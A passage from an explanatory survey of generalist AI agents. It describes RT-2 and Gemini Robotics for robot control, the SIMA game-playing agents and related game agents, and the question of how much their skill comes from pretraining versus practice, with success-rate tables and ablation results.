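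PaLM-E showed the kind of transfer that Gato mostly hadn't. Less than a tenth of its training mixture came from robots, and the rest was general text and images. In a simulated planning task with only 320 examples, training on the full mixture more than doubled the success rate compared with training on that robot's data alone. The transfer was in planning, however, and PaLM-E still relied on smaller policies that could already carry out the movements.

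*RT-2* (2023) removed this division by having the pretrained model produce the movements itself. It introduced the term vision-language-action model for a pretrained vision-and-language model that researchers train further to output actions. The method is simple:

1. The model receives the current camera picture and a question asking what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, such as picking up an apple.
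2. It answers with a string of eight whole numbers. One indicates whether to end the task, three give the change in the hand's position, three give the change in its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens.
3. The software converts the numbers into a movement, the arm carries it out, and the process starts again with a new picture.

Each number except the stop signal identifies a bin, as in Gato's encoding of torques, but each range of movement has 256 bins instead of 1,024. If a movement falls in bin 160, the model writes "160".

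The team built RT-2 on two existing models, PaLI-X and a 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it could directly output the numbers that represent movements. PaLM-E did not, so the team reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent movements. They trained both on a mix of web and robot data so that the models would keep what they had learned from the web while learning to move.

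The main difference from Gato was that RT-2 started with a model that could already recognize an apple and answer questions about it, while Gato started with random weights.

The robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. The most useful baseline is RT-1, an earlier, much smaller model trained on data from the same robots. Another baseline, MOO, used a pretrained vision-and-language model only to find the object named in the instruction. The table gives success rates in percent. The harder versions of each test differed more from the training data.

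| Test | RT-1 | MOO | RT-2 on PaLI-X | RT-2 on PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 92 | 75 | 91 | 93 |
| Unseen objects, easier | 31 | 58 | 70 | 84 |
| Unseen objects, harder | 43 | 48 | 62 | 76 |
| Unseen backgrounds, easier | 71 | 38 | 96 | 75 |
| Unseen backgrounds, harder | 9 | 41 | 48 | 71 |
| Unseen environments, easier | 26 | 19 | 63 | 36 |
| Unseen environments, harder | 14 | 3 | 35 | 33 |
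| Average of the unseen tests | 32 | 35 | 62 | 62 |

RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on familiar tasks, but it did better when something was new. We would expect this if web pretraining contributes knowledge that the robot data lacks.

Another set of instructions required knowledge that the robot data did not contain. The robot might have to move a banana to the number equal to two plus one, or a can to a picture of a particular celebrity. RT-2 succeeded in 60% of attempts when built on PaLI-X and 40% when built on PaLM-E, compared with 17% for RT-1.

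RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, so these comparisons alone can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. To test this, the team trained a 5-billion-parameter version of PaLI-X in three ways and repeated the tests on unseen objects, backgrounds and environments. The model succeeded in 9% of attempts when trained from random weights. When trained from the pretrained weights, it succeeded in 42% with robot data alone and 44% with web data mixed in. The full model, with 55 billion parameters, reached about 62%.

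This is the best evidence from the period on de Freitas's claim. Larger models did better once they had been pretrained on web data. Without that pretraining, a network with 5 billion parameters did much worse than RT-1, which had about 35 million. Scaling up a robot policy was of little use while the amount of robot data stayed the same, but became worthwhile when web data was added.

RT-2's larger size slowed it down. The 55-billion-parameter version ran on a cluster of Google's AI chips and sent the robot one to three commands a second, while Gato's designers had kept their network small, aiming for 20.

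RT-2 could apply its skills to new objects and follow instructions in new words, but it did not learn new movements from the web. It could pick up an object that was not in its robot data, using a grasp it had learned from that data. Captioned photographs from the web contain a lot of information about what things are but very little about how much force to use on them.

### Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's current robot models follow RT-2's approach, with its Gemini models as the starting point. Results for the 2025 version suggest that movement was still the hardest thing to generalize. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives progress scores, which credit partly completed tasks, for several kinds of novelty:

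| What is new | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (conditions like those in training) | 0.83 |
| Appearance of the scene | 0.81 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.76 |
| The task | 0.70 |
| The movements required | 0.54 |

A change in appearance, which had reduced the performance of Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent to almost nothing, lowered the model's performance by only 0.02, while the need for new or adapted movements lowered it by 0.29. The model did better than its predecessors on all of these tests, so movement was improving too, but from a lower level.

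Its successor extended the approach from the upper body to whole humanoid robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. A smaller model in the same family can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. RoboCat needed 1,000 examples for its three-fingered gripper, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

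Fine hand movements remained unreliable. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in just 36%. It sealed a ziplock bag in 40%. A two-armed robot with simple grippers succeeded in 74.2% of general picking and placing attempts. These tasks test dexterity more than generalization, but the results suggest that the model can often identify the right action before it can perform it reliably.

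Google DeepMind introduced the newest model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on November 10 as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The company says this one model can adapt to unexpected tasks and work with robots of any size or shape, from tabletop arms to full humanoids, a much wider range of bodies than Gato's single real arm. It also reported a 96% success rate in a trial at Mercedes-Benz, where the robot picked out parts and packed them (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). That is good evidence that the model can be reliable at a factory task, but weak evidence about how it would do at a task it had never practised.

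## How do the SIMA agents learn to play 3D games?

Robot recordings are slow and expensive to collect, and a robot that makes a mistake can break something. Players of modern 3D video games also have to navigate, handle objects and use tools. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* that if an agent crashes a spaceship in a game, its developers can restart the game.

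Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first SIMA, short for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, in March of that year. SIMA 2 followed in November 2025, with a full paper in December. Both agents learned mostly from recordings of people playing games, but SIMA 2 started from a Gemini model that could already use language, and its training ended with reinforcement learning.

### Pixels in, key presses out

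A SIMA agent receives the picture on the screen and a written instruction, such as "collect carbon", and acts by pressing keys and moving the mouse. Its task is to follow the instruction, whether or not doing so earns points. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) of Google DeepMind contrast this with the company's earlier agents, which mastered games with a clear objective.

The agents get no privileged information, meaning anything about the game that a human player couldn't learn from the screen. OpenAI Five did, and so did Gato in many of its tasks. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor there, called playing in real time from the screen alone "hard mode".

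Abi Raad and colleagues accepted the extra difficulty because using the same inputs and outputs in every game let them add new games without designing an interface for each. Recordings of human players were also already in the right form for imitation learning. And an agent with a person's controls could, in principle, do anything a person can do in a game, even a game it had never played.

The SIMA team chose commercial games for their variety. Language models had improved by training on very broad data, and the team hoped agents would too. In Goat Simulator 3 the player is a goat that headbutts things, in Satisfactory they build factories on an alien planet, and in No Man's Sky they fly between planets and mine them. A single scene may contain hundreds of objects. The team also used simpler environments built for research, where they could test particular skills more easily.

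Commercial games have drawbacks for training. They keep running while the agent computes its next move. Each running copy of a game needs a graphics processor, so the team couldn't run thousands of copies at once, the way RL researchers often do with simpler games. And the games don't record whether a player has followed an instruction like "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". These problems probably help explain why SIMA 1 learned by imitation alone.

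### SIMA 1

Google contractors recorded the training data in two main ways. Some played freely, and annotators later added instructions to match what the players had done. Others worked in pairs, where one person watched the screen and gave instructions and the other carried them out. The paired recordings link words to actions more reliably, because a description written afterwards may not match what the player was trying to do.

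SIMA 1 processed images with SPARC, a model pretrained to match pictures with text, and Phenaki, a model pretrained to predict video. The team trained both further on game data. The language component started from random weights, so SIMA 1 was limited to the vocabulary of its training instructions. A policy network combined the images, the instruction and a memory of earlier frames, and output eight actions at a time. To allow for delays, the team trained it to predict actions for a moment slightly after the latest frame.

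Most of the instructions took less than about 10 seconds to carry out. The user had to give longer tasks one step at a time.

An agent that imitates people may pick up their habits and pay too little attention to the instruction. If most players run forward when they reach a road, running forward becomes likely whatever the user has asked for. SIMA 1 counteracted this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. The software ran the policy with the instruction and again without it, then adjusted the score of each possible action:

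guided score = score with instruction + λ × (score with instruction − score without instruction)

Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the instruction is to turn right. Running forward scores 2.5 with the instruction and 3 without it, while turning right scores 2 with it and 1 without it. Without the adjustment, the agent would run forward, because 2.5 is higher than 2. If λ is 1, running forward falls to 2 and turning right rises to 3, so the agent turns right. SIMA 1 did noticeably worse without guidance in the three research environments where the team tested this.

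On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA 1 succeeded in 34% of attempts, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for a version trained without instructions. The judges were strict, and some players apparently failed because they did something unnecessary, such as opening the spaceship's menu before recharging a mining tool.

Training on many games at once helped SIMA 1, which performed 67% better on average across seven environments than agents trained with the same method on only one environment each. On Atari, by contrast, a specialist network did better than Gato. One likely reason is that 3D games have more in common. In most of them, walking and clicking on an object to pick it up work in much the same way. Each single-game agent also had a limited supply of human recordings, while Gato had plenty of Atari recordings.

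The pretrained image models also helped. When the team replaced them with a vision network trained from scratch, overall performance clearly fell, although the difference was not statistically significant in three of the seven environments.

### SIMA 2's actions are text

SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model, like RT-2. It consists of a single model, Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast member of Google's Gemini family. According to *SIMA 2*, the model's input is recent frames at 720p, the user's instructions, and the text the model has produced so far.

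Its output is also text. The model writes its actions in a fixed format, which ordinary software converts into mouse clicks, mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keys. The output can also include replies to the user and internal reasoning, and the model chooses which to produce at each step. SIMA 1 could not output words, so it could not ask what an unclear instruction meant or report that it had finished.

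Gemini models without further training complete few of the game tasks, so DeepMind first trained Flash-Lite on recordings of human play. Most of these came from free play and paired recordings like those used for SIMA 1. The team cut the recordings into short clips, each with one instruction. Players also started from saved points in a game and attempted set tasks, such as crafting a stone axe. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

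The team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data, as RT-2's developers had done with web data, so that the model could still reason and hold a conversation. SIMA 2 kept most of Gemini's ability in mathematics, science and coding, though its scores fell.

Recordings of people playing contain no reasoning, and little of the dialogue an agent would need. To add both, DeepMind picked a relatively small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, write thoughts and remarks that fitted the scene and the player's next actions. DeepMind calls the result bridge data. Because Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning afterwards, it may not match what the player was thinking. Bridge data also includes examples of correcting a mistake, answering questions about the scene and standing still once a task is complete.

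After this supervised training, the agent learned through RL with verifiable rewards, which are given by an automatic check. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked for success. If the instruction was to collect wood, for example, the function might look for the message the game displays when a player picks some up. The agent attempted the task from the saved state, and training made successful behaviour more likely. Other tasks asked a question about the scene and rewarded a correct answer.

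DeepMind got most of the tasks by placing people in random game states and asking them to explore and suggest things to do nearby. It also ran its checking functions over the human recordings to find moments when a player had achieved something, and turned those into tasks. It then removed any task that a person couldn't complete within a time limit.

Unlike DQN, SIMA 2 learned to play from people before it began RL. Its RL tasks were also ones that people had shown to be possible, so it probably succeeded often enough to learn from the start of RL. The team later had SIMA 2 practise in unfamiliar worlds, with Gemini models setting the tasks and scoring the attempts.

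### A house the colour of a ripe tomato

In one episode, a user tells SIMA 2 to "go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." The current frame shows a red house down the street on the right. The software adds this frame and the instruction to the model's input.

The model first writes a line of internal reasoning, which identifies the red house down the street on the right as the target. This line becomes part of its input, so the next actions can depend on a colour and a direction that the user never mentioned. The model then replies to the user and writes its first actions. In a game with standard controls, these might move the mouse right to turn the camera and hold the W key to walk. The software carries them out, the game returns new frames, and the process repeats until the agent reaches the house.

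The model learned from pretraining that ripe tomatoes are red, and from human play how to walk to a house. SIMA 1 would probably have struggled with this instruction, because it learned language from game recordings and couldn't write out an intermediate step.

SIMA 2 can also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. When a user sent emojis of an axe and a tree, it inferred that it should chop down a tree. In No Man's Sky, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. SIMA 2 walked over to one and used the text on the screen to answer that they appeared to be plants containing carbon. DeepMind chose these examples to illustrate what the agent can do, so they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

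### How DeepMind measured success

Abi Raad and colleagues trained an agent to imitate recorded play and found that its accuracy at predicting moves in recordings it hadn't trained on was at most weakly related to its success in the game, except for the most basic skills. That accuracy is easy to measure, but to evaluate the agent they had to let it play and have a person or a program judge the result. DeepMind used three kinds of evaluation for SIMA 2.

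| Evaluation | How it works | Where DeepMind used it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Software checks the environment's internal state, such as whether a cube is off the ground | Research environments |
| Programmatic | Software checks the text and colours on the screen and the agent's key presses | Commercial games |
| Human | Five people watch a video of the attempt and judge it | Tasks in commercial games that are hard to check automatically |

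The internal state is available only to the software that scores the attempt. The agent still has to work from the picture.

These tests are harder than the ones used for SIMA 1 in 2024. In some, a message indicating success must stay on the screen for several seconds, so an agent can't pass by briefly opening the right menu by accident. Others limit how much the agent may do after completing the task. In tasks with several steps, the agent must complete every step. DeepMind also ran SIMA 1 on the new tests, and its success rates were lower than on the old ones.

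For comparison, people who had played the games while recording training data attempted the same tasks under the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and players often ran out of time because they weren't always paying attention at the start, the connection lagged, and some controls required quick, precise movements. DeepMind therefore also measured how people did with no time limit, as a rough upper bound on performance.

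### Close to human players, except in a fight

SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in its training games, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The improvement over SIMA 1 was about the same whether people or software judged the attempts. The gap between SIMA 2 and people is wider when people have unlimited time.

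Results varied by skill. SIMA 2 nearly matched people at interacting with machines and characters, and at managing objects, such as dropping a stone or buying a chair. It was further behind at gathering resources, and it still struggled with combat, which includes hunting. To hunt a deer in Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer runs, the chase takes split-second decisions and some luck. People also did much better at combat without the time limit, so the limit accounts for part of the difficulty.

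It is hard to say what caused the overall improvement, because SIMA 2 used a different base model and different training data from SIMA 1 and added a stage of RL. DeepMind published no game scores for SIMA 2 before RL, so the contribution of that stage is unknown. RL helped GEA considerably, so a sizeable effect is plausible here too.

DeepMind wrote in its announcement of *SIMA 2* that the agent also had trouble with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning, and with checking whether it had reached its goal. Its memory was short because a longer history would have made it too slow to play in real time.

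### Gemini Pro as planner

The need for speed was also why DeepMind built SIMA 2 on Flash-Lite, which is generally less capable than Gemini Pro. To get the benefits of both, the team tried using Gemini Pro as a planner. At regular intervals, Gemini Pro processes the recent video and writes SIMA 2 a new instruction. It also writes itself a summary to read the next time it runs, so it can use information from events no longer in the video.

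PaLM-E had similarly divided the work between two models. This arrangement lets DeepMind replace the planner with a newer Gemini model while SIMA 2 continues to handle the controls.

In one demonstration, the user supplied a diagram of how to build a campfire, and the two models gathered materials, found the campfire in the building menu and placed it. In another, the user told the agent to do the opposite of every later instruction, so it moved left when told to go right and opened the inventory when told to close it. The user and the agent also played a version of twenty questions, in which the agent explored and asked questions to work out which object the user had in mind. DeepMind gave no success rates for the pair of models, so their reliability is unclear.

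### Longer games since SIMA 2

Google DeepMind does not appear to have released a SIMA agent newer than SIMA 2, which launched as a research preview for a small group of academics and game developers. Moufarek and Bolton still described SIMA 2 as the current version in August 2026, and Google DeepMind's home page still featured it in early November.

Moufarek and Bolton also describe a research partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online. This space game has run since 2003, and thousands of players share its single universe. The research starts in an offline copy of the game. Its goals include long-term memory and planning over weeks, months or years. Those goals address two of SIMA 2's main weaknesses.

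Other researchers have made progress on long tasks with much the same interface. The agent in *Lumine* (2025), published in the same month as SIMA 2's announcement, completed a one-hour mission in the game Genshin Impact as efficiently as an expert player. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that the agent's successor can finish whole games, and that it completed the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours using only the screen, keyboard and mouse. The new agent combines a detailed history of the last 24 seconds with a longer record covering several minutes.

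Lumine 2 trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Like SIMA 2, it began as a pretrained model, in this case Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B (Faisal, 2026, *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*). Zou concludes that operating the controls is no longer the main obstacle, and that the agent's recurring failures come from limits in memory and in learning during play. Finishing a story is a somewhat different test from SIMA 2's, because the game supplies each objective, while a SIMA agent has to do whatever a user asks.

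Agents can also manage long tasks by controlling a game through code instead of the keyboard and mouse a human would use. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents controlled their characters by writing programs with Mineflayer, a code library for Minecraft bots. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. These were general-purpose coding agents not built for Minecraft, so the result is strong evidence that such models can pursue a plan for more than a day. But they relied on program commands, and Mineflayer works only in Minecraft.

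## How much of SIMA 2's ability comes from pretraining and how much from play?

SIMA 2 learned from Gemini's pretraining on text, images and video, and from play, which includes both recordings of people playing and the agent's own practice. The cleanest way to separate their effects would be to retrain the agent without one of them and repeat the tests. DeepMind tested Gemini models that had no game training, which gives a good idea of what play added, but it published no results for a SIMA 2 that started from random weights. The nearest substitute is SIMA 1, which had less pretraining but also differed in other ways. The results suggest that SIMA 2 needed play to control a game at all, and that pretraining helped it a lot in games it had never played.

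### Gemini without game training

The SIMA team tested two ordinary Gemini models on the automatically scored tasks from SIMA 2's ten training environments, after working hard on prompts that would get both models to write their actions in the right format. *SIMA 2* reports that Flash-Lite, the agent's starting model, completed 3.2% of the tasks, and the more capable Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The SIMA 2 agent completed about 65% of tasks in its training games. That figure covers a somewhat different set of tasks, but the gap is far too wide for that difference to explain.

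The paper concludes that competent action in 3D worlds is "not an emergent property of current large-scale pretraining" and that developers have to train it separately. This is convincing for Flash-Lite, because the paper compares the same model before and after game training.

We can't tell from the low scores what the untrained models lacked. A model may be able to state that wood comes from trees and identify the tree on the screen, but fail to move the mouse the right distance to face it. Some tasks also had time limits of a few seconds, and if the games kept running while Gemini Pro computed its moves, it would have failed some of them just by being too slow.

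*Lumine* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other general models in Genshin Impact with much easier controls. The models could call ready-made functions, such as turning by a given number of degrees or attacking, instead of pressing keys, and the game paused while they computed. They still did far worse than a version of Lumine that had only imitated human play and had not yet had its main training in following instructions. Difficulty with the keyboard therefore doesn't fully explain their poor results. The paper also mentions that the models had trouble recognizing fine visual detail, which matters when the target is a small plant in long grass.

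### SIMA 1's ablations

Abi Raad and colleagues ran several ablations on SIMA 1, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to measure how much it contributed. These ablations come closer to a controlled test than any comparison between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2.

The drop in performance without SIMA 1's pretrained image models is evidence that pretraining helped, since the play data stayed the same. But part of the drop may come from the replacement network's different design, which was chosen because training the original image models along with the agent had worked badly in early trials. The experiment also measures only the value of visual pretraining, since no version of SIMA 1 had a pretrained language component.

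Other ablations kept the pretrained image models and changed the gameplay the agents trained on. In one, SIMA 1 outperformed agents trained on a single environment by 67%. Those agents had the same image models, so the gain came from play in other games.

Abi Raad and colleagues also trained agents on all but one environment and tested each agent on the one left out. These agents almost always did better than an agent trained without instructions and sometimes matched a specialist trained only on the test environment. Goat Simulator 3 is the fairest test, because the team had not tuned the image models on images from the game either. There, the agent that had not trained on the game scored about as well as the specialist.

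This is less impressive than it sounds, because the team had little Goat Simulator data and the specialist was probably weak. The specialist was better at interactions specific to the game, while the agent new to the game was better at skills common to many games, such as walking down a hill or grabbing an object of a particular colour. Some skills therefore carried over from play without any help from a pretrained language model.

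### Two games that neither agent had trained on

DeepMind tested SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 on two held-out games: ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft. The Minecraft test used 50 tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each in 15 different starting configurations. SIMA 1 managed only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26.

The 52% figure appears to count any kind of task that the agent completed at least once, so it doesn't mean that SIMA 2 succeeded in 52% of its attempts. *SIMA 2* describes the lead in overall success rate only as "over 10%" in each game, so the result is better evidence of the range of tasks the agent can complete than of how reliably it completes them.

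The web is full of material about Minecraft, so Gemini had probably learned in pretraining what cobblestone looks like and which tools can mine it. Its pretraining data should have contained much less about ASKA, which only became available in June 2024. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 in both games, so its advantage probably didn't depend on pretraining data about the particular game.

In one of DeepMind's examples, SIMA 1 had learned about campfires in its training games but struggled to find one in ASKA, where they look different. SIMA 2 spotted something in the distance that might be a campfire, walked over to check and reported that it had found one. It could presumably do this because Gemini had learned from a huge variety of pictures what campfires have in common. SIMA 2 could also use unfamiliar menus by reading the buttons.

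In The Gunk, a third held-out game, the player cleans up a planet with a suction device that none of the training games had. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. From the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen, it worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. Gemini could already read the words, but the habit of using that button probably came from play.

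DeepMind also tested video game players who had not played ASKA or Minecraft, giving them written notes on the controls and basic rules. It counted only first attempts, because the players picked up a game's mechanics within two or three tasks. The players succeeded in about 19% of attempts on a subset of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

The SIMA team took this as a sign that the agent was approaching the level of a person new to the game, but cautioned against reading much into a direct comparison. The subsets were small, and people tended to fail because they ran out of time, while agents tended to fail because they explored badly. The comparison also leaves out the players' greatest strength, which was how quickly they improved. SIMA 2's weights stayed fixed during these tests, so it had no comparable way to improve from one task to the next.

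### Why SIMA 1 is a poor control

Gemini is only one of several changes from SIMA 1 that could explain the increase from two kinds of Minecraft task to 26. SIMA 2 is almost certainly a much larger network. Its training games included Space Engineers, which was new, and two games that the original SIMA 1 had not trained on. Its data also included reasoning and dialogue, and its training ended with RL. The team kept ASKA and Minecraft out of the RL stage, but practice in other games may still have helped the agent in these two.

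SIMA 1 already had pretrained image models, and SIMA 2 added much more pretraining along with several other changes.

A proper test would train Flash-Lite's network on SIMA 2's data twice, starting once from Gemini's weights and once from random weights. In a test of this kind on a robot, reported in the RT-2 paper, pretrained weights raised success in unfamiliar conditions from 9% to more than 40%. Gemini's pretraining could therefore plausibly account for a large share of SIMA 2's held-out results, which would fit the kinds of success DeepMind describes, but nobody has measured that share.

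### What the game training cost Gemini

Training a model on something new can damage what it already knows, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Long strings of key presses and mouse movements look nothing like the text Gemini learned from, so the risk was high. *SIMA 2* compares the agent with the original Flash-Lite on three standard tests. The table gives the change as a percentage of the original model's score.

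| Test | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had answered 60% of the science questions correctly, for example, the final agent would answer about 48% correctly.

The paper calls the losses in mathematics and science "modest", which is fair compared with what could have happened. Other researchers have found that training a vision-language-action model only on actions can destroy its ability to hold a conversation, and SIMA 2 can still converse, reason and write code. But its science score fell by almost a fifth, which is substantial for a model that is supposed to stay general, especially since the team mixed ordinary Gemini data into the training to prevent this.

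The paper also reports that RL caused no significant further decline, although the loss in coding doubled while the mathematics score partly recovered. An AIME exam has only 15 questions, so some of the change in the mathematics score may be noise.

### Game agents from other laboratories

Four other agents help separate the effects of play and pretraining. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built two of them, Game-TARS and Lumine. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses no language model, from the chip company Nvidia and several universities. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Script2Play, an agent that learned without any recordings of people, from Pennsylvania State University and the games company Roblox.

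| Agent | Starting model | Play used in training | Result in unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-TARS (October 2025) | Seed-VL-1.5, a vision-and-language model | More than 20,000 hours, from about 500 games | Outscored GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on most maps of the shooting game Doom |
| Lumine (November 2025) | Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-and-language model | 1,731 hours of Genshin Impact, with instructions or reasoning added to some recordings | Finished the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail |
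| NitroGen (January 2026) | SigLIP 2, an image model | 40,000 hours of online video, from more than 1,000 games | After fine-tuning, up to 52% better than the same network without the earlier play |
| Script2Play (November 2026) | Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-and-language model | 150 hours by scripted players, in Minecraft and 41 generated games | Averaged 0.64 out of 1 in five games, against 0.47 for the best general model tested |

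#### Play in other games

Game-TARS suggests how much play in other games can add. Its success rate on Minecraft tasks rose from 42% to 65% when the team added 200 billion tokens of such play to its training data. It reached 72% when they also added both general material, such as captioned images and questions about pictures, and recordings of agents doing other computer work. The play made the larger difference. However, every version of Game-TARS began as a pretrained model, so the experiment measures what a little extra general data adds to a model that has already had a great deal, and it can't show whether play matters more than pretraining.

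NitroGen is a better test of play without language. Some players post videos online with a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, where the pressed buttons light up. Magne and colleagues trained a network to recover the players' actions from these pictures in thousands of videos. It identified button presses with 96% accuracy. They hid the controller picture when training the agent so that the agent couldn't copy the actions from it.

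NitroGen was then trained on every game except one, fine-tuned on that game, and compared with an identical network trained only on that game, using the same data and computing power. Training on the other games first improved results by 10% on average in a game viewed from above and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. With only 30 hours of data from the 3D game, the gain was 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and 5% in tasks specific to that game.

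These gains are relative, so an improvement of 52% could mean going from 40% success to about 61%. The comparison network also learned by imitating recordings, not by trial and error as DQN did. But the pattern matches SIMA 1's results in Goat Simulator 3. Play in other games helps with what games have in common but does little for what is specific to one game. NitroGen also has no language model, so it can't follow instructions or plan ahead.

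#### How much play, and what kind

*Lumine* tracked what its model learned as the hours of play increased. Within 100 hours, the model could reliably pick up nearby objects. It learned to fight and use menus after around 1,000 hours. Finding its way around and understanding the game's puzzles needed the most data, and it still made mistakes at both when the data ran out.

The team also tried skipping this stage and training only on recordings with instructions. This model did worse overall, particularly on hard tasks, but was slightly better at talking to characters. Players in the longer recordings had mostly run past the characters, and the model trained on those recordings had learned to do the same.

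Lumine learned to play in Genshin Impact and then completed long missions in two other games, Wuthering Waves and Honkai: Star Rail, with no further training. Both games resemble Genshin Impact in many ways, though, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same developer. SIMA 2 probably faced a bigger change when it moved to ASKA and Minecraft, but its tasks there were much shorter.

Hours are a crude measure of play because long stretches of a recording may teach a model very little. In Game-TARS's data, more than 90% of actions repeated the one before. Standard training on this data taught a model to copy its last action. It was right 59% of the time overall, but only 12% of the time on a separate measure that excluded repeats. When the team gave repeated actions less weight in training, accuracy on that measure rose to 39%, and success in combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%.

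Script2Play avoids much of this waste by generating its own demonstrations. A coding agent receives a description of a skill, such as jumping gaps while dodging lasers. It writes a small game that requires the skill, along with a check for success and a scripted player. The script can read the exact position of everything in the game, but it acts through the ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. Automatic tests reject games that a player could win by standing still or holding down the forward key. The system keeps only the successful runs, and the model learns to imitate them from the picture and the instruction alone. Gato similarly learned from a bot that could use information hidden from Gato, but people had written that bot and its environment.

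Liu and colleagues tested whether scripted play was better for training than human play. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same Minecraft tasks, one with about 8.7 hours of human play and the other with the same amount of scripted play. On tasks kept out of training, the copy trained on scripted play led by 10 to 18 percentage points throughout. A third copy trained on 40 hours of human play did better with menus but still fell well short of the scripted copy overall. All three started with the same pretraining, so the difference came from the quality of the play.

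The benefits of play can be specific to the skills practiced. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained versions of the model on different combinations of combat, obstacle courses and dodging. The versions without combat practice scored zero in an unfamiliar shooting game, so neither the model's general knowledge nor its other practice made up for the missing skill. Practice on obstacle courses hurt performance in a game about surviving on a platform, because the model kept running forward and fell off.

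Using a much larger pretrained model also didn't make up for the lack of play. An untuned Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters averaged 0.11 in the five unfamiliar games, while Script2Play averaged 0.64 with about a hundredth of the parameters. Training on a variety of games seems to have mattered too, since a separate version built on an older Qwen model and trained only on Minecraft scored 0.03, little better than random play.

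### General models in Minecraft a year later

Liu and colleagues also report newer general models' results on a set of Minecraft tasks, which complicate DeepMind's 2025 conclusion. Their paper lists no game training data for the commercial models.

| Model | Average success in Minecraft tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.3% |
| Script2Play | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.9% |
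| Game-TARS | 64.5% |

These figures can't be compared directly with SIMA 2's 26 out of 50, because DeepMind used different tasks. But they show that a general model can now match or beat agents trained on thousands of hours of play, at least in Minecraft. DeepMind's claim was about "current" pretraining and may well have been right about the Gemini models of 2025, but it is no longer safe to assume that a general model needs training on games to succeed at such tasks.

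The improvement also should not be attributed to pretraining alone. Commercial developers disclose little about their training data, which may include recorded play, and they train their models further after pretraining, including on tasks that involve taking actions. Minecraft is an easy case for a model that has learned from the web, because people have written so much about it.

In the five unfamiliar games, Liu and colleagues found that Script2Play still did much better than the general models, even though the games paused while each model computed its next move. But the strongest general models in that comparison were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than those in the Minecraft table. Testing Gemini 4 on SIMA 2's original tasks, with the games running in real time, would give a much better idea of how much game training a new SIMA agent would need.

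## How does a Genie model generate a world that responds to actions?

Most of the game agents described so far learned from recordings that pair each picture with the player's action. Most gameplay video on the internet contains only pictures and sound, with no record of the actions, though a viewer who sees a character jump can guess that the player pressed a button.

The lack of recorded actions in video is also an obstacle to building environments, because a world model has to predict what will change when an agent acts. Researchers had usually trained such models on video and actions recorded together. Video generators could learn from captioned clips, but users had to describe the whole clip in advance and couldn't steer it frame by frame. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Google DeepMind model that learns from video alone and still lets a player choose an action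 at every frame.

Reed and de Freitas worked on Gato before Genie. Gato was trained to predict actions, and its training did not count errors in predicting images. Genie instead learns to predict images, while the player chooses the actions.

### Thirty thousand hours of platform games

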